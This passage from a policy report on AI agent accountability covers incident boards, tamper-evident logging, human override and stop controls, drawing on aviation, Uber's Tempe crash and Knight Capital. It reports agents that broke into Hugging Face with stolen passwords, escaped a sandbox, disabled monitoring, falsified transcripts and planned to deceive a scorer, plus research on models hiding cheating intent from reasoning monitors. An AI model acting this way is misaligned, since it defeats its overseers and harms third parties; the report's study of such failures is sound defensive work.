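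Developers would first object that an investigation exposes trade secrets. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the extracts from its agents' reasoning and removed details of the research model's training. The law lets the NTSB publish trade secrets only where safety requires it, and only after notifying the company. METR's team worked on OpenAI's premises, which shows that outsiders can examine sensitive records without taking them away. Neither arrangement rules out a leak, and the stolen design of a frontier model would be worth more than the designs of most aircraft parts. The board would therefore need strict security, but the risk of a leak doesn't justify having no board.

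Legal exposure is a harder problem. Alabama based several of its requests on OpenAI's blog post, and Bonta's complaint relies partly on the company's disclosure that its agents could disable monitoring. A lawyer reading either document would advise the next developer to publish less. A legislature could keep an investigation board's conclusions out of damages suits, as American law does for the NTSB's. That would not have helped OpenAI against California, which is seeking civil penalties and court orders rather than damages, and wider immunity would weaken prosecutions like those that punished Cruise. The most defensible compromise is probably aviation's, which gives honest participants limited protection while lying to an investigator remains a crime.

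Qualified investigators are also scarce. Developers employ much of the expertise, and even METR's team had to rely on one of the models under investigation. A party system would let a board borrow engineers from the developer, but with the conflict of interest that RAND described. The board could also borrow engineers from rival developers, though they would have their own reasons to want a harsh finding. Britain's AI Security Institute has suitable staff, but it would need to stand aside from any inquiry into its own July incident. The shortage is a reason for a small board that takes a few serious cases a year.

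The United States has already tried a board of this kind for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Joe Biden ordered in 2021, consisted of officials and industry experts and had no subpoena power. Its 2024 report on the theft of government emails from Microsoft's systems concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. The report shows that a board can be blunt without subpoena power if the company cooperates, as Microsoft did. But in January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A board established by statute would have been harder to abolish.

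An AI board would need the power to order a developer to preserve a model after an incident and run it under supervision. METR's team could read what the research model had done, but could not give it the same task again to see what changed its behaviour. The NTSB's custody of wreckage is only a rough parallel, and preserving and running a model is much more hazardous than handing over a damaged engine.

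## Logging: what must be recorded so that an agent's acts can be reconstructed

Investigators can subpoena only the records that someone kept. Hugging Face reconstructed the July 2026 attack partly from logs the agents had left behind, but the next victim may not have such logs. In aviation, road transport and finance, regulators made recorders compulsory after accidents that investigators struggled to explain.

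### Three uses of a log

A log can help people reconstruct an event afterwards, detect one while it is happening, or prove that a company followed its rules. One set of records rarely serves all three purposes well. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly separates auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents.

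The log must record every action in order, including failed attempts, because an early failure often explains what the agent tried next. It must also be kept until someone knows to look for it. Anthropic found its models' April intrusions only in late July, when it searched its test records. If it had deleted those records after sixty days, it would have lost the evidence from April.

Detection needs far less data than reconstruction, but needs it within seconds. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring can catch. A program usually reads the data, and it must be able to block the agent or alert someone who can. More data doesn't always help. OpenAI's monitoring tool detected the network scanning on 27 June, and the staff who responded understood where it came from but let the test continue.

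To prove compliance, a company needs to show an auditor, possibly years later, which rules were in force, who approved each exception and when someone last tested the controls. A log that records all of this can still be useless to an investigator. The online shop could prove that an engineer had approved all four hundred changes to its website and still not know which one broke the payments.

| Purpose | What to record | How long to keep it | Who needs access |
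|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Every attempted action, its target, authority and result | Long enough for late discovery, often a year or more | Investigators, after an incident |
| Detection | A few signs of unusual behaviour | Days or weeks | Monitoring software, and staff who can stop the agent |
| Proof of compliance | Rules, approvals, tests and exceptions | As long as an authority can bring a case | Auditors and regulators |

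### Flight recorders

Three Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in flight in 1953 and 1954 with no survivors. David Warren, an Australian chemist who had worked on the crashes, proposed a device that would record the pilots' voices and the instrument readings and survive an impact. Officials showed little interest, and pilots objected to being spied on. In June 1960 an airliner crashed into the sea near Mackay in Queensland, killing all 29 people aboard, and the inquiry could not establish why. The judge leading the inquiry recommended recorders, and Australia became the first country to make cockpit voice recorders compulsory.

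American regulators required flight data recorders twice in the 1940s but withdrew the rule each time because airlines could not get reliable equipment. From July 1958, airliners that flew above 25,000 feet had to record time, altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration. The United States also required voice recorders from the mid-1960s.

The five measurements that regulators required flight recorders to capture in 1958 turned out to be too few. Two Boeing 737s crashed in 1991 and 1994, killing 157 people, and the NTSB eventually concluded that in both cases the rudder had probably moved the opposite way to the pilots' command. Neither recorder had captured the rudder's position, so the NTSB at first could not explain the 1991 crash and took more than four years to explain the 1994 one. In 1997 the FAA raised the requirement for new aircraft to as many as 88 measurements. Regulators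 could not have known in 1958 that investigators would need the rudder's position, and whoever writes the first list of log fields for AI agents will probably miss something too.

Flight recorders have also failed to keep a full record. Voice recorders on American airliners stored only the last two hours. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, nobody switched the recorder off after landing, and it recorded over the event. Congress voted that May to require 25 hours. In December 2024, both recorders on a Jeju Air 737 in South Korea stopped about four minutes before a crash that killed 179 people, apparently because the aircraft had lost electrical power. An agent's log could stop in the same way if the logging software runs on the server that the agent is repairing.

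### Recorders in cars

An event data recorder in a car saves a few seconds of speed, braking and steering data around a crash. The United States has never made these recorders compulsory. NHTSA set a standard format in 2006 for carmakers that chose to fit them, and in 2019 it dropped a plan to require them because nearly all new cars already had one. The EU has required them in new models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. To protect drivers' privacy, EU law forbids the recorder to store the last digits of the vehicle's identification number, which would identify the individual car.

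UN Regulation 157, which came into force in January 2021, covers systems that steer and brake by themselves on motorways. It requires a second recorder in the car, because speed and braking data can't show whether the driver or the system was in control. This recorder stores a time-stamped entry whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, overrides the driver's input or starts an emergency manoeuvre. It must hold 2,500 entries, which the regulation treats as about six months of use, and the maker must protect it against erasure.

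The timing of these entries can determine who is blamed. NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system struck stopped emergency vehicles and similar obstacles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. A log of only who was driving at impact would have shown the human, who had almost no time to react. Agents also hand work back to people when they get stuck, so their logs need to record the time and the state of the work at each handover.

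### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell almost 1,000 points. According to The Fiscal Times, the SEC was shocked at how hard it was to work out what had happened. Trading was spread over about fifty competing venues, each with its own records. The SEC and the CFTC took nearly five months to publish their full account. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, they concluded that a large investor had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

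Trading halts followed within weeks. On 26 May 2010, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*, the SEC also proposed a single record of every order. Exchanges and brokers would report each time an order was placed, passed on, changed, cancelled or filled, and a central database would use a common identifier to link these reports into one history. Older systems mostly held completed trades. Some traders manipulate prices by placing orders they plan to cancel, which only a record that includes cancelled orders will reveal.

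The SEC proposed the audit trail twenty days after the crash, but the system took 14 years to complete. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the agency adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported full implementation in July 2024. Fortune (2015) noted on the fifth anniversary of the crash that nobody had yet built the system. The Department of Justice had only just charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, in connection with the crash.

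The database also cost more to run than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' original budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Their 2026 budget, after several rounds of savings, is about $156 million. Building the system had already cost more than $500 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. Much of the overrun came from the volume of data. The plan allowed for roughly 14.6 trillion records a year, but the database took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

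The privacy objections were stronger than the SEC had expected. The database was originally meant to hold customers' names, birth dates and social security numbers next to their trades. Critics said that this exposed investors to warrantless government surveillance and gave hackers a target. An industry lobbyist quoted in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) called it "a honeypot". The SEC dropped the most sensitive details in 2020 and the last of the personal data in January 2026. Each customer still has a code in the database, so an official can follow one customer's trades across every market, but must ask the broker for the name.

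That arrangement would suit agents because their logs can include whatever they have read, such as customers' emails, medical details and sometimes working passwords. Giving each customer a code and holding the names elsewhere would let an investigator trace events without opening everyone's data. But it would add delay. Brokers have ten working days to answer a request through the SEC's older electronic system, which is too slow to help stop an attack in progress.

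The SEC has been shrinking the audit trail throughout 2026. In March it allowed the exchanges to delete data more than three years old and approved a cap on spending, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). On 20 November, Randall reports, it proposed to replace Rule 613 with a rule requiring exchanges and brokers to report much the same information directly to the SEC. Congress, rather than the industry, would pay for the system. A federal appeals court had struck down the industry's funding arrangements in 2025. SIFMA, a trade body for brokers and banks, had asked in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* for direct SEC control and public funding. The public can comment for 60 days once the official notice appears, and the existing system stays in place until the SEC adopts a final rule.

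The audit trail is also less useful for its original purpose because it covers shares and share options but not futures, which the CFTC supervises. The selling that regulators blamed for the Flash Crash took place in futures. An investigator of a similar crash today would have a detailed record of how it spread through the stock market but would need the CFTC's data to see how it began. An agent that works across several companies' systems would leave a similarly divided record, with no regulator responsible for joining the parts.

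### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act lists specific fields only for systems that recognise people from a distance by their faces or other biometric features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

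Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires deployers to do the same, unless another law, particularly on data protection, sets a different period. Both duties cover only logs that the company controls. When the shop's agent deletes a file, the most reliable record may belong to the cloud company, which could be neither the agent's provider nor its deployer.

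These duties do not apply yet. After the postponement, they begin in December 2027 for listed high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The agents in the July 2026 breach would not have been covered even if the duties had been in force, because hacking tests are not on the list. The case can still be used to test the six-month minimum. The first known warning at OpenAI dates from 8 May, and on 3 August fifteen attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Six months would have been ample, but if the letter had arrived in mid-November, when California sued, the earliest logs could already have been deleted.

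The larger weakness is that Article 12 defines logs by their purpose and doesn't list the fields they must contain. A provider could serve the stated purposes reasonably well by recording every error and version change, yet omit the person on whose behalf the agent was acting. Technical standards may fill this gap. Legislators mostly had in mind systems that produce a decision or a score, which can be reconstructed almost entirely from the input and output. Those two records are not enough to reconstruct the acts of an agent that takes four hundred steps using borrowed passwords.

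### Identity, authority and tamper-evidence

Banks have thought about logging more than most deployers because their regulators already expect them to explain every payment. JPMorganChase's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, proposes that each agent have its own identifier and that a firm be able to tell an agent's acts from those of people and ordinary software. Depending on the risk, the firm would also record who or what started the agent, which tools and stored memories it used, and each decision to allow or refuse an action. When one agent passes work to another, the records should show how the authority changed.

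JPMorganChase concedes that many of these practices are new and that firms apply them unevenly. It also wants regulators to avoid fixed technical requirements. A large bank has an interest in that flexibility, but it argues convincingly that a deployer that buys an agent from another company can record only what the supplier lets it see.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a practical way to record delegated authority by extending the protocols behind the "sign in with" buttons on websites. A user's login produces a digital token that identifies the user, and the agent has its own token. A third token, which the user signs, links the two and states what the agent may do. A website that receives all three can check them before acting and store them with the record of the action.

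A log also has to resist alteration, by the agent or by an embarrassed company. The usual method is a hash chain, which Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey applied to audit logs in the 1990s. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint of each entry is computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n)

Each log entry's fingerprint depends on the entries before it, so changing entry 200 changes its fingerprint and every later one. The company can give the latest fingerprint to an outsider every hour, so that any later tampering with earlier entries shows up as a mismatch.

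A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when it was written. Some of the agents in the July 2026 breach put false commands and results into their own transcripts, and a hash chain would have preserved them unchanged. The program that carries out a command should therefore write the entry. In the shop, this would be the cloud company's server, which carries out the deletions and can record them without relying on the agent's report.

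### One deleted backup

Suppose the shop's agent overnight deletes a storage volume holding the only backup of customers' orders. A good log entry would let a reader answer six questions.

| Question | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | Time, tool call and target | 02:14:07, delete volume "orders-copy" |
| Who acted? | Agent, run and model version | Checkout agent, run 318, model version of 2 March |
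| For whom? | Person who set the task, and any agent that passed it on | Duty engineer, through the planning agent |
| With what permission? | Scope, expiry, rule applied and approval | May delete temporary files until 06:00; volume labelled "temporary"; no approval needed |
| With what effect? | Result, and the state before and after | Succeeded; 40 gigabytes removed; no other copy |
| Is the entry genuine? | Writer of the entry, and its fingerprint | Cloud company's server; matches the chain |

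The cause is now fairly clear. The agent stayed within its permissions, but somebody had labelled the only backup as temporary. The shop should correct its labels and require approval before an agent deletes the last copy of anything. Retraining the model would probably achieve nothing.

Now suppose the shop runs three agents, one to repair the checkout page, one to cut cloud costs and one to answer customers, and all three use a single credential called "shop-automation". The cloud company's entry reads: 02:14:07, shop-automation, delete volume "orders-copy", succeeded. The shop can still tell what happened and when, but not which agent did it, who set the task or whether another agent passed it on.

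A shared credential must allow everything that any of the three agents needs, so the successful deletion shows only that at least one of them was supposed to have that power, not whether the agent responsible was. The checkout agent may have trusted a bad label, or a malicious email may have tricked the customer-service agent into deleting data it should never have touched. Those faults need quite different repairs. The shop also can't shut out the agent responsible without cancelling the credential for all three.

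Investigators can recover some of this by comparing the time of the deletion with each agent's own transcript. That works well if only one agent was busy at 02:14, but less well if there were hundreds or if the transcripts are unreliable. OpenAI had deliberately given many of its research agents one shared credential for its software store, which it removed from new research work on 5 and 6 July. The company was still able to attribute many later acts to particular agents, so reconstruction is possible with a shared credential, but it depends on what other records exist.

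Separate identities are of little use when an agent logs in with someone else's credentials instead of its own token. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used other people's passwords, so on Hugging Face's servers they looked at first like ordinary users. The developer can partly make up for this by recording all traffic that leaves its network and which agent sent it, but only if the agents have not found another way out.

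### Whether written reasoning is a record

Many models write out a chain of thought, their reasoning in ordinary language, before they act. This is the only part of the log that bears directly on motive, and the dispute over why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face depended largely on it. The agents had written openly about deceiving the scorer, which a list of commands would not have revealed.

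A model's chain of thought is a record of what the model wrote, and it often influences what happens next because the model reads it back as it continues. It is much less certain that the text is a true account of why the model acted. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring this text as a promising way to spot an intention to misbehave, but warns that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that developers could easily lose the ability to do it through their training choices.

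Results from late 2026 suggest that a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable as a record. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports AISI's finding that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One test measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can solve such problems without written working can also plan a fair amount without leaving a record.

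AISI also told models to leave particular things out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests show that models can omit things when told to, but AISI has no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use.

Training can turn that ability into a habit. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment with a model that cheated at coding tasks during training. The researchers penalised the model whenever a second model found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide its intention and went on cheating. Anyone who judged it by its reasoning alone would have greatly overestimated its improvement.

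Investigators should give an agent's written reasoning more weight when it is incriminating than when it looks innocent. If an agent writes that a server is out of bounds and then attacks it, the text is good evidence that the attack was not a misunderstanding. If the text contains no such admission, investigators learn little from it, and they will learn less as models get better at reasoning without writing it down. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. For example, a deleted backup is visible without the reasoning, but a falsified test result may not be.

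A model's written reasoning is still worth keeping. Storing it costs little compared with investigating without it, and a law could require it to be kept alongside the log of actions. That duty would have to fall on developers, because many of them show customers only a summary. It is harder to decide what authorities may do with the text. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and prosecutors will want the most revealing evidence available. But a developer that expects to lose lawsuits over its models' written reasoning has a motive to train them to write less about misbehaviour, and the models could learn to conceal it, as the model in OpenAI's experiment did. Restricting the use of this text, as aviation restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings, would weaken that motive but make some prosecutions harder.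 The restriction would also need to come with a ban on training models to hide what they are doing.

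## Human override: whether a supervising person can take over in time

Human override is supposed to prevent harm, while a log helps people explain it afterwards. Override works only if the supervisor notices the problem, understands it, and has enough time, permission to act and controls that respond.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the July 2026 attack until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Staff had noticed the scanning on 27 June and had two weeks to act, but they did not understand why agents that left one another messages were dangerous. The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes knew at once that something was wrong but had only minutes to work out what. Authority fails when an agent carries on after the user has tried to interrupt it, which *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists among the ways agents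 fail their users.

A person can step in before an agent acts, while it works or afterwards. If the online shop's agent needs approval to delete a server, it waits for the engineer's answer, so the engineer has time but must understand the request. Under supervision, the engineer watches the agent work and must notice problems without being alerted, before the next step makes them worse. Review afterwards helps only with what the shop can still undo. The engineer can restore an old setting but can't recall customers' addresses that the agent has emailed to a stranger. Errors can also spread before anyone reviews them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* cites a faulty access check written by an agent from the software company Lovable. The check let in the people it should have kept out, and it ended up in more than 170 apps without anyone noticing.

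### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The best-documented failure of supervision happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across the road. She died at the scene. The NTSB, which investigates serious road crashes as well as air accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

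| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Software's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Saw no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
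| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although the company trained its human operators to expect them.

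Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently for nothing. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, hard braking could only have softened the impact, and Uber had programmed the software to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In simulations that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo found that its system would have avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her path and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

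The remaining safeguard was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again from six seconds to one second before the impact. Phone records showed a television programme streaming throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. The steering wheel and brakes worked, and a person in the road is an obvious hazard, so override failed in Tempe because Vasquez did not notice Herzberg in time.

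Uber had made this failure more likely. About five months earlier, it had removed the second employee from each car so that it could put more cars on the road. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though those they reviewed between April 2017 and February 2018 had shown 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing, among the contributing factors. It also called the distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so companies should plan for it.

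### What followed the crash

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The defence maintained that Vasquez had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone, and that a crash was bound to happen eventually once Uber put only one person in the car.

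Uber stopped its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018 at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving business to a rival, Aurora.

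The NTSB asked the road safety regulator, NHTSA, to make developers submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to check that their safeguards, including the monitoring of operators' attention, were adequate. NHTSA (2020) declined, saying that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way forward. NHTSA still lists both recommendations as open. The NTSB also asked Arizona to have experts vet applications for testing. Twenty months after the crash, Arizona had changed nothing, and any other developer could still test there as Uber had.

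Pennsylvania issued guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced it. The guidance asks for a second person in the front of any car tested above 25 mph, or extra training for a single operator. The scheme is voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state had applied by late 2019.

Federal law has moved slowly since NHTSA's 2021 order on crash reporting. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that a vehicle is safe, and make it available to regulators. The bill would also allow cars without steering wheels, whose passengers could not take over. A House panel advanced it in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles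 Hit Roads* (2026), but in June Holland & Knight (2026) still could not tell whether the responsible committee would agree on wider legislation.

### Why people stop checking

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automatic system less carefully as it proves reliable. In a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers carry out two simulated flying tasks while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability rose and fell. Volunteers whose only job was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. That last result is discouraging for AI agents, because people use them so that they can do something else. In later comments on automated trucks, the NTSB wrote of the "absolute necessity"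 of an effective countermeasure to complacency.

An agent that stops and asks for approval avoids part of the problem, but people get used to the requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of them, according to an Anthropic figure quoted by tianpan.co (2026). This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may deserve approval. Stronger evidence comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, which spares people hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often approval works.

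A controlled experiment suggests that attention alone would not be enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded where 36 people looked, what they checked and how confident they felt while completing programming tasks with an agent. The agent sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. They ran generic checks that produced no useful evidence, or found evidence of the defect and misread it. The study was small and covered only programming, but an engineer approving a database repair would face much the same difficulty.

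Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* describes a study in which a simulated assistant's mistakes made people only slightly warier. The assistant asked to use personal data, and about 95% of participants let it share some data automatically at least once. When it began asking for data irrelevant to the task, the proportion choosing "always" fell from roughly 83% to 74%.

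Experienced users seem to change how they supervise an agent rather than stop supervising it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which they turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. This could be a sensible move from approving each action to watching for trouble, if they know when to look. Self-reports are little help in judging whether they do. In the survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of software practitioners said they paid close attention to permission requests, and the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were also confident.

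### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the most detailed legal attempt to make override work. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Besides overriding or halting the system, the people in charge must, in proportion to the risk, be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
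- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Like the Act's logging duties, these rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

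The Act therefore covers a supervisor's ability to notice problems, understanding of the system and authority to intervene, but it sets no standard for whether they can intervene in time. A court might read such a standard into the word "effectively". Until one does, a deployer could put a trained supervisor with a working stop button in charge of forty busy agents and reasonably claim to have complied.

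### The arithmetic of review

The July 2026 breach shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a person had spent one minute on each of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators recovered:

17,600 actions × 1 minute ÷ 60 ≈ 293 hours

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the length of the campaign at about four and a half days, or 108 hours. The agents averaged one action every 22 seconds over that time. If each action took a minute to review, three people would have had to be on duty at all times. The 7,677 actions on 11 July alone would have needed 128 hours of review, or sixteen people each working an eight-hour shift without a break.

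OpenAI can afford sixteen reviewers, so the calculation does not prove that human review was impossible. But it covers only one campaign in a test of tens of thousands of agents, and nobody knew beforehand which of them would attack. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, so the reviewers would have spent days reading mostly failed attempts, and attention lapses during such work. A minute is also very little time to understand a command that makes sense only in light of the previous hundred.

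Reviewers would not have needed to catch everything, though. Refusing the first use of a stolen password could have blocked one route and alerted OpenAI to the rest. Presenting the actions in groups would also help. Hugging Face sorted them into about 6,280 groups, which would take 105 hours to review at a minute each, a little over a third of the original time. But it did this afterwards, when it already knew it was looking at an attack.

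### Asking people less often

The most common proposal is for the agent to ask for approval only when an action is risky or hard to reverse. JPMorganChase suggests that firms consider an action's consequences and whether anyone can undo them, then decide whether to prohibit the action, require one or two people to approve it, or leave it to the agent.

The July agents would have passed many such checks. According to Fortune, every destructive command they sent to the cloud provider was a dry run, a simulation that changes nothing. A rule that stopped only destructive commands would have let these through, while the agents learned what their stolen access allowed. Copying a password also destroys nothing, but nobody can take the knowledge back. Some commands don't show what they will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking instruction to run a set-up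 script, which authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses cases where each step is permitted but the combination is not. The conventional approval screen in that study shows reviewers neither the details of the command nor what the agent did earlier, so they could hardly spot such a combination.

Some products have the user approve a whole plan instead. This is less tiring, but the approval covers only the steps in the plan. If the agent's first repair fails, it will improvise, and the user won't have approved what it does next.

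Another option is to have software review the agent and call a person only when something looks wrong. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes screening by risk as the only approach that promises both few interruptions and strong security, although the evidence came from research rather than products in use. The reviewer can miss a failure or interrupt an agent that would have succeeded. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test for AI supervisors, allows one intervention per task and counts both as mistakes. Uber faced the same choice with its brakes and accepted the delay to avoid false alarms. Even a correct alarm needs a person who understands it, as OpenAI's response on 27 June showed. If the reviewer and the agent are similar models, the same misleading text may fool both.

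Narrowing an agent's permissions depends less on human alertness than the other methods do. If the shop's agent cannot delete backups, it doesn't matter whether the engineer is watching. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut approval requests by 84%. This protection fails if the agent can escape the sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did through a software store they were allowed to use. Tight limits also make an agent less useful, so people loosen them, as nearly all the participants in the data-sharing study did at least once. Even so, narrow permissions are the best starting point because they leave fewer dangerous acts for the other methods to catch.

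Financial regulators disagree about how much to expect from the human supervisor. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* reports that at Bank of England meetings in February 2026, firms described the idea of a person in every decision as "challenged by the rise of agentic AI" and asked to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. One of the main American bank regulators still wants human oversight built into firms' workflows. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives the best reason to do so, which is that somebody has to judge the agent's actions as they happen, because reviewing finished work misses many errors and no test can cover every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent.

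That is a good argument for live supervision, but not for having a person approve every step, which the evidence suggests people do badly. A person can probably make a handful of well-explained decisions a day with care, and a deployer can measure whether they do. JPMorganChase recommends studying patterns of approvals and overrides for signs of rubber-stamping. Airports go further by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine and counting how many they catch. A deployer could likewise mix harmless but plainly improper requests in with an agent's real ones, and a regulator could ask what proportion its reviewers refused.

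## Stop controls and stop orders

When a supervisor can't correct an agent in time, the remaining option is to stop it. In the online shop, "kill switch" can mean either the button an engineer presses or the limit that trips automatically. Politicians often use the term for a government's power to order a company to stop a system. Such an order takes much longer to work than either stop control.

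### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, lost control of the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened.

The New York Stock Exchange was opening a new scheme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written code to take part. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no marker on each order. Knight's technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and one of them did not copy it to the last of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

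Power Peg split a customer's order into many small ones and originally stopped once it had traded enough shares to fill the order. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the traded shares and never retested the rest of the program. Any order that reached the eighth server with the flag set would now start Power Peg, which could no longer stop itself when the order was filled.

At about 8:01 on the morning of the launch, a Knight system began sending staff emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

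After the market opened, 212 small customer orders triggered the old code. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

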